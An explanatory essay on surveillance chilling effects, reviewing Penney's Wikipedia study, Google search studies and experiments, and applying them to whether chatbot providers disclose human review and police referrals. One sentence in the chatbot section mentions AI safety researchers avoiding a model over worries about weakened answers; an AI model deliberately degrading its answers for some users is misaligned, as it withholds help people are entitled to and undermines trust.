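Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, describes how the difficulty of proving that people held back has caused lawsuits in the United States to fail. In February 2013, for example, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to government surveillance, partly because it did not count the plaintiffs' fear of being watched as an injury. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has explained that if courts accept people's word that they held back, anyone can make the claim, but if courts demand proof of what people would otherwise have said, hardly anyone can provide it.

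### Reading about terrorism after June 2013

Four months after that ruling, newspapers began reporting on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting data about internet users on a huge scale. Penney used the sudden publicity to test whether people avoided reading about certain subjects afterward.

Penney started with a list of terrorism-related words that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and found 48 matching articles on English Wikipedia, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". People viewed these articles 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. He also asked 415 internet users to rate the topics from 1 to 5. The average was about 2 for how likely they thought they were to get into trouble with the government for reading about a topic, and 2.62 for how likely they would be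 to avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Both scores are below the middle of the scale, so most topics caused only mild concern.

Average monthly views were 19 per cent lower after the revelations than before. But an average cannot distinguish a sudden drop from a decline that had already begun, so Penney fitted one straight line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. Leaving out random variation, the model is:

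V = a + bt + cD + ds

V is the number of views in a month, t is the number of months since the start of the data, D is 0 before the revelations and 1 afterwards, and s is the number of months since the revelations. The trend before June 2013 is b, the immediate change is c, and the change in the trend is d.

Penney left the article on Hamas out of most of his analysis because two wars in Gaza had raised its monthly views from about 72,000 to around a million. Views of the other 47 articles had been growing by about 41,000 a month (b = 41,421). They fell at once by nearly 700,000 (c = −693,617) and then declined by about 26,000 a month (b + d, where d = −67,513).

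| English Wikipedia articles | Immediate drop | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | Just under 25% | Growth turned into decline |
| The 30 most sensitive of these | 26% | Growth turned into decline |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% (not significant) | Earlier decline continued |
| All articles | 15% | Growth continued |

Penney infers that people became afraid to read about terrorism but had no reason to avoid articles about bridges or ports. The infrastructure articles support this well, but the domestic security articles, which cover subjects such as government agencies, support it less clearly. He describes their 19 per cent drop as statistically insignificant, but his table shows a probability of about 1 in 100 that chance alone would produce a drop that large, which researchers normally count as significant. When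 he corrected for how each month's views tend to resemble the previous month's, the drop shrank to 7 per cent and was no longer significant. The drop for the terrorism articles stayed at 25 per cent.

### Other reasons for the drop

The 15 per cent fall across English Wikipedia shows that something else was also reducing traffic in June 2013. Penney subtracts that fall and still attributes a drop of about 10 percentage points to surveillance. The summer holidays could explain part of this remaining drop if schoolwork accounts for a larger share of reading about terrorism than of reading about other topics. The data include only one earlier summer, so it is hard to tell.

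The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's care with the statistics but points out that his view counts for individual articles cover only desktop computers, when readers were moving to phones. His figures for all of Wikipedia include phones, so the difference between growth there and decline in the terrorism articles is partly due to counting different devices. However, a gradual move to phones does not explain a sudden drop, and it should have affected the infrastructure articles too.

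The long-term effect is less certain than the immediate one. Penney's data end 14 months after the revelations, and he acknowledges that he cannot say what happened later. Page-view counts up to 2019 suggest that traffic to the terrorism articles began to grow again, although the older counts have gaps and the counting method changed. Views in five other language editions show no clear drop in 2013, even though the NSA was mainly interested in foreigners.

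*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) also found a fall in Google searches. The study examined 282 search terms in 11 countries. People had rated how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the government or cause difficulty with a friend. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, puts the fall in American searches for terms sensitive to the government at 5 per cent. Another version of the study put the fall for such terms at about 10 per cent. Penney had better data, because Wikipedia publishes actual page views, whereas Google publishes only an index of how popular a search is.

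Lumley (2014), a statistician, noticed that other kinds of private search had fallen by a similar amount. He wrote that either something besides surveillance was responsible or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for pornography. The second explanation could be right, because people may dislike a stranger knowing about an illness or a sexual interest even if the stranger has no power to punish them. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker reports that people in America's ten largest trading partners also searched less for personal terms such as "eating disorder". But Lumley saw a fall only in the United States in the results he discussed, so the pattern across countries is somewhat uncertain.

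Some of the missing searches may also have moved elsewhere. Traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose sharply after June 2013. If people looked up topics such as eating disorders there instead, the drop in Google searches overstates how much they held back. Neither study could follow individuals from one website to another.

A change in a company's own practices offers a closer comparison with AI services. In March 2012, Google began to combine the data it held on each user across its products. Sensitive searches then fell by an estimated 3 to 7 per cent relative to ordinary ones, and searches about health fell the most. The effect lasted only a month or two.

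### What people report and what they do

The effect looks much larger in surveys. Between 20 and 45 per cent of 1,202 Swiss internet users reported in 2020 that they held back from various online activities because of data collection. In another of Penney's studies, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, people predicted how they would react to hypothetical situations. They expected government surveillance and personally addressed legal threats to deter them most. Penney adds in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017) that the effect was greater among women, younger people and those who knew more about the NSA revelations. People making such predictions may overestimate how cautious they would be.

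*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people react to mentions of data collection. Over six weeks, 827 people in German-speaking Switzerland received 19 prompts on their phones or computers, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. Software randomly decided each time whether the material would mention the collection of people's data. For example, one article was about abortion bans in US states, and the version that mentioned data collection was about women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared the authorities could use the data. Participants thought the study was about how they read the news.

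After reading about data collection, people were on average 0.17 points less comfortable, on a scale from 1 to 5, sharing an opinion on the subject. The odds that they would search for information and paste in a link to what they found fell by 13 per cent, which would reduce a share of 50 per cent to about 47 per cent. The odds that they would answer a personal question fell by 23 per cent.

Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of website traffic before and after a scandal. But the feeling of being watched may not be what made people less comfortable. The articles raised that feeling by less than a tenth of a point, about half as much as they lowered comfort with sharing opinions. Some articles also described frightening consequences, such as prosecution after an abortion, which alone could have made people cautious. Festic and colleagues left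 out two of the 19 topics because the articles on them had not increased the sense of being watched. Leaving them out may have made the average effect look a little larger.

Festic and colleagues think the effect is greater in daily life than in their experiment. Participants already knew that companies collect their data, so the articles told them little new. In follow-up discussions, some also said they had trusted the university more than they would trust a company. Festic and colleagues may be right, but the evidence is again people's own accounts of how they behave. Women and older people were less comfortable online to begin with, but reading about data collection did not clearly affect them more than others, which differs from Penney's survey.

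Evidence from actual posts is mixed. Matias, Mou and colleagues (2020), in *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, studied 9,818 Twitter accounts with more than five million tweets between them. Their preliminary results suggest that people posted less after receiving an automated copyright complaint. Part of that decline could be in posts that broke copyright law, which the complaints were meant to stop. Other researchers examined seven million comments on Facebook pages to see how people responded when Germany introduced a law in 2017 to make social media companies remove hate speech. They found a slight rise in deletions for two months but no other sign of self-censorship. Someone who receives a complaint about their own post has more reason to hesitate than someone who reads about a new law. A wrongly flagged chatbot user may therefore become more cautious than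 one who has only seen the provider's general notice.

### What people tell chatbots

A chatbot user often has to reveal more than an encyclopedia reader. A woman can look up a medicine on Wikipedia without explaining why, but a chatbot can advise her properly only if she mentions her pregnancy or her drinking.

According to DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a third of users tell chatbots things they keep from other people, as do 56 per cent of AI enthusiasts. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has an interest in making this sound alarming. The survey appeared a year after OpenAI's disclosure about police reports caused anger, so the disclosure evidently did not stop people from confiding in chatbots. But the figures don't show how many of them knew that staff might read their conversations, or how much others held back.

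Some evidence suggests that people keep using a chatbot but tell it less. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit discussions about mental health, found users who worried that developers might read their conversations and who worded their prompts to protect themselves. A provider that counted conversations about depression would not notice this, because the count could stay the same while people left out the drinking, debts or suicidal thoughts that would have changed the chatbot's answer.

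The loss can be serious for people who rely on the answer. The women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) often made decisions about their sexual and reproductive health based only on what a chatbot told them. They also worried that providers might censor information about abortion or contraception in some states. A woman who expects censorship can still ask, but if she expects asking to get her reported, she may decide without any information.

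None of these three sources compares what people wrote before and after they learned about human review or police referrals. The AI safety researchers who avoided Claude Fable 5 are a closer example, but they worried about weakened answers, not surveillance. The evidence on chatbots is therefore thin, especially for users in legal trouble, who may have the most to fear from a report to the police.

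### Is disclosure to blame?

Studies of Snowden's 2013 leak seem to provide an argument against telling users about monitoring. The NSA had been collecting data for years, but people began to read less about subjects such as dirty bombs only after the leak told them so. By this argument, if a chatbot provider doesn't disclose its monitoring, lawful users will keep asking about their health and legal problems, and almost none of them will come to harm.

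*Sharing is Daring*, an experiment on consent and privacy, gives this argument some support. It suggests that prominent notices and consent options can push people to conform and so cause the inhibition that privacy law is supposed to prevent.

An invented example shows how strong the argument for silence can look. Suppose a million lawful users each have a sensitive question, and a notice about monitoring would stop 5 per cent of them from asking it. If the provider says nothing, those 50,000 people get their answers. If its classifier wrongly flags one lawful conversation in a thousand, staff will read the conversations of about 50 of them. By saying nothing, the provider has helped about 49,950 people and exposed about 50 to a review they would have chosen to avoid.

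This calculation is flawed because it would justify almost any secret monitoring with a low error rate, including the NSA's, and because it treats all 50,000 people as if they had the same amount to lose. Those who hold back are probably not a random selection. They may include a defence lawyer with a client's secrets or a woman who lives where abortion is a crime. For either of them, a stranger reading the conversation could be a disaster. Unlike the provider, they know their own circumstances. Festic and colleagues make a related distinction between a chilling effect and a sensible decision to keep something private. A notice will produce both, and a fall in sensitive questions does not show how much of the fall is due to each.

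Some of those 50,000 people could also avoid the monitoring by taking their question to a doctor, a lawyer or a model on their own computer, but only if they know about it. A provider can make a notice less frightening by monitoring less. It could flag fewer lawful conversations, let fewer employees read them, or delete them sooner. A provider that stays silent has less reason to do any of this, because it never sees the users a notice would have driven away.

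People may still find out about secret monitoring, since employees leak documents and arrests get into the news. The 2013 studies measured what happened after this kind of discovery, not what happens when an organisation explains its monitoring at the start. It is reasonable to expect discovery to do more damage, because people learn about the monitoring and the concealment together and may wonder what else they have not been told.

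The available figures don't confirm this, however. Google searches for sensitive terms fell by roughly as much after Google's 2012 policy change as after Snowden's leak. The drop on Wikipedia after the leak was larger and lasted longer, but Wikipedia is a different website with a different kind of data, and the leak was about a government that can arrest people. A provider that expects users to discover its monitoring anyway has a good reason to disclose it, but nobody has shown how much worse the effects of discovery are than those of disclosure.

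### Would a more precise notice frighten fewer people?

Legal scholars disagree about what causes chilling effects, and the answer affects how a provider should word its notice. In 1978, Frederick Schauer attributed them mainly to uncertainty about the law and fear of punishment. If he is right, clear rules should reassure everyone who is well within them. Solove places more weight on the collection of information itself, which people may fear will lead to embarrassment, misuse or being labelled a deviant. Penney thinks his results fit Solove's account better, because there was little sign that the authorities had ever punished anyone for reading Wikipedia. On Solove's account, a precise description of the monitoring might not reassure users much.

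A chatbot provider could tell users, "We may review content for safety purposes." Or it could explain that software checks conversations for signs of planned violence, that trained staff may read a flagged conversation, and that the company does not report users to the police for self-harm or drug use. Someone who wants to ask about an overdose has good reason to prefer the detailed notice. But it may alarm a person who had never imagined that staff could read conversations and who would have ignored the short one.

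Experiments give some hints about which effect is larger. In *Is knowledge power?*, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught some of 500 mostly female Austrian students facts about data collection and others how to protect their privacy, and studied the students' browser histories. Neither kind of teaching significantly changed what the students did online, and those who had learned the facts felt less inhibited over time. Understanding data collection apparently did not frighten them, which is encouraging for precise notices. However, they were learning about data collection in general, not about staff who might call the police.

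The details of a notice can affect how people respond, and an accurate detail may make them either more or less cautious. In a 2023 experiment with 540 Americans, notices about cookies (which websites use to track visitors) and about content moderation both made people uneasy, but only the cookie notice made them hold back. Work on advertising in the United States and the Netherlands found that the effect depended on how a company collected its data.

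Many people may not react to a notice. Before their main experiment, Festic and colleagues tested their materials on 2,974 people. The news articles made people feel more watched, but a short notification about data use had no additional effect. Such a short notice probably frightens few lawful users and, for the same reason, informs few of them.

A precise notice also weakens deterrence. If a provider promises to report only threats of violence, a fraudster learns that he may lose his account but that the provider won't report him to the police. The provider could limit this effect by making promises only about the subjects where fear of being reported does the most harm, such as self-harm, and keeping the rest of its policy general.

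None of these experiments compared a vague notice about safety monitoring with a precise one, but a large provider could easily do so. It could randomly show new users the vague notice, the precise one or an unrelated message of the same length, and use software to count how many then asked about health, self-harm or the law. If 5 per cent of users normally raised these topics in their first conversation, about 120,000 users in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall to 4.75 per cent. The count would miss people who asked but left out important details, so the provider would also need to measure how much users revealed. OpenAI could learn something without an experiment by comparing what logged-out ChatGPT users asked before and after it introduced the warning it had promised Canadian regulators.
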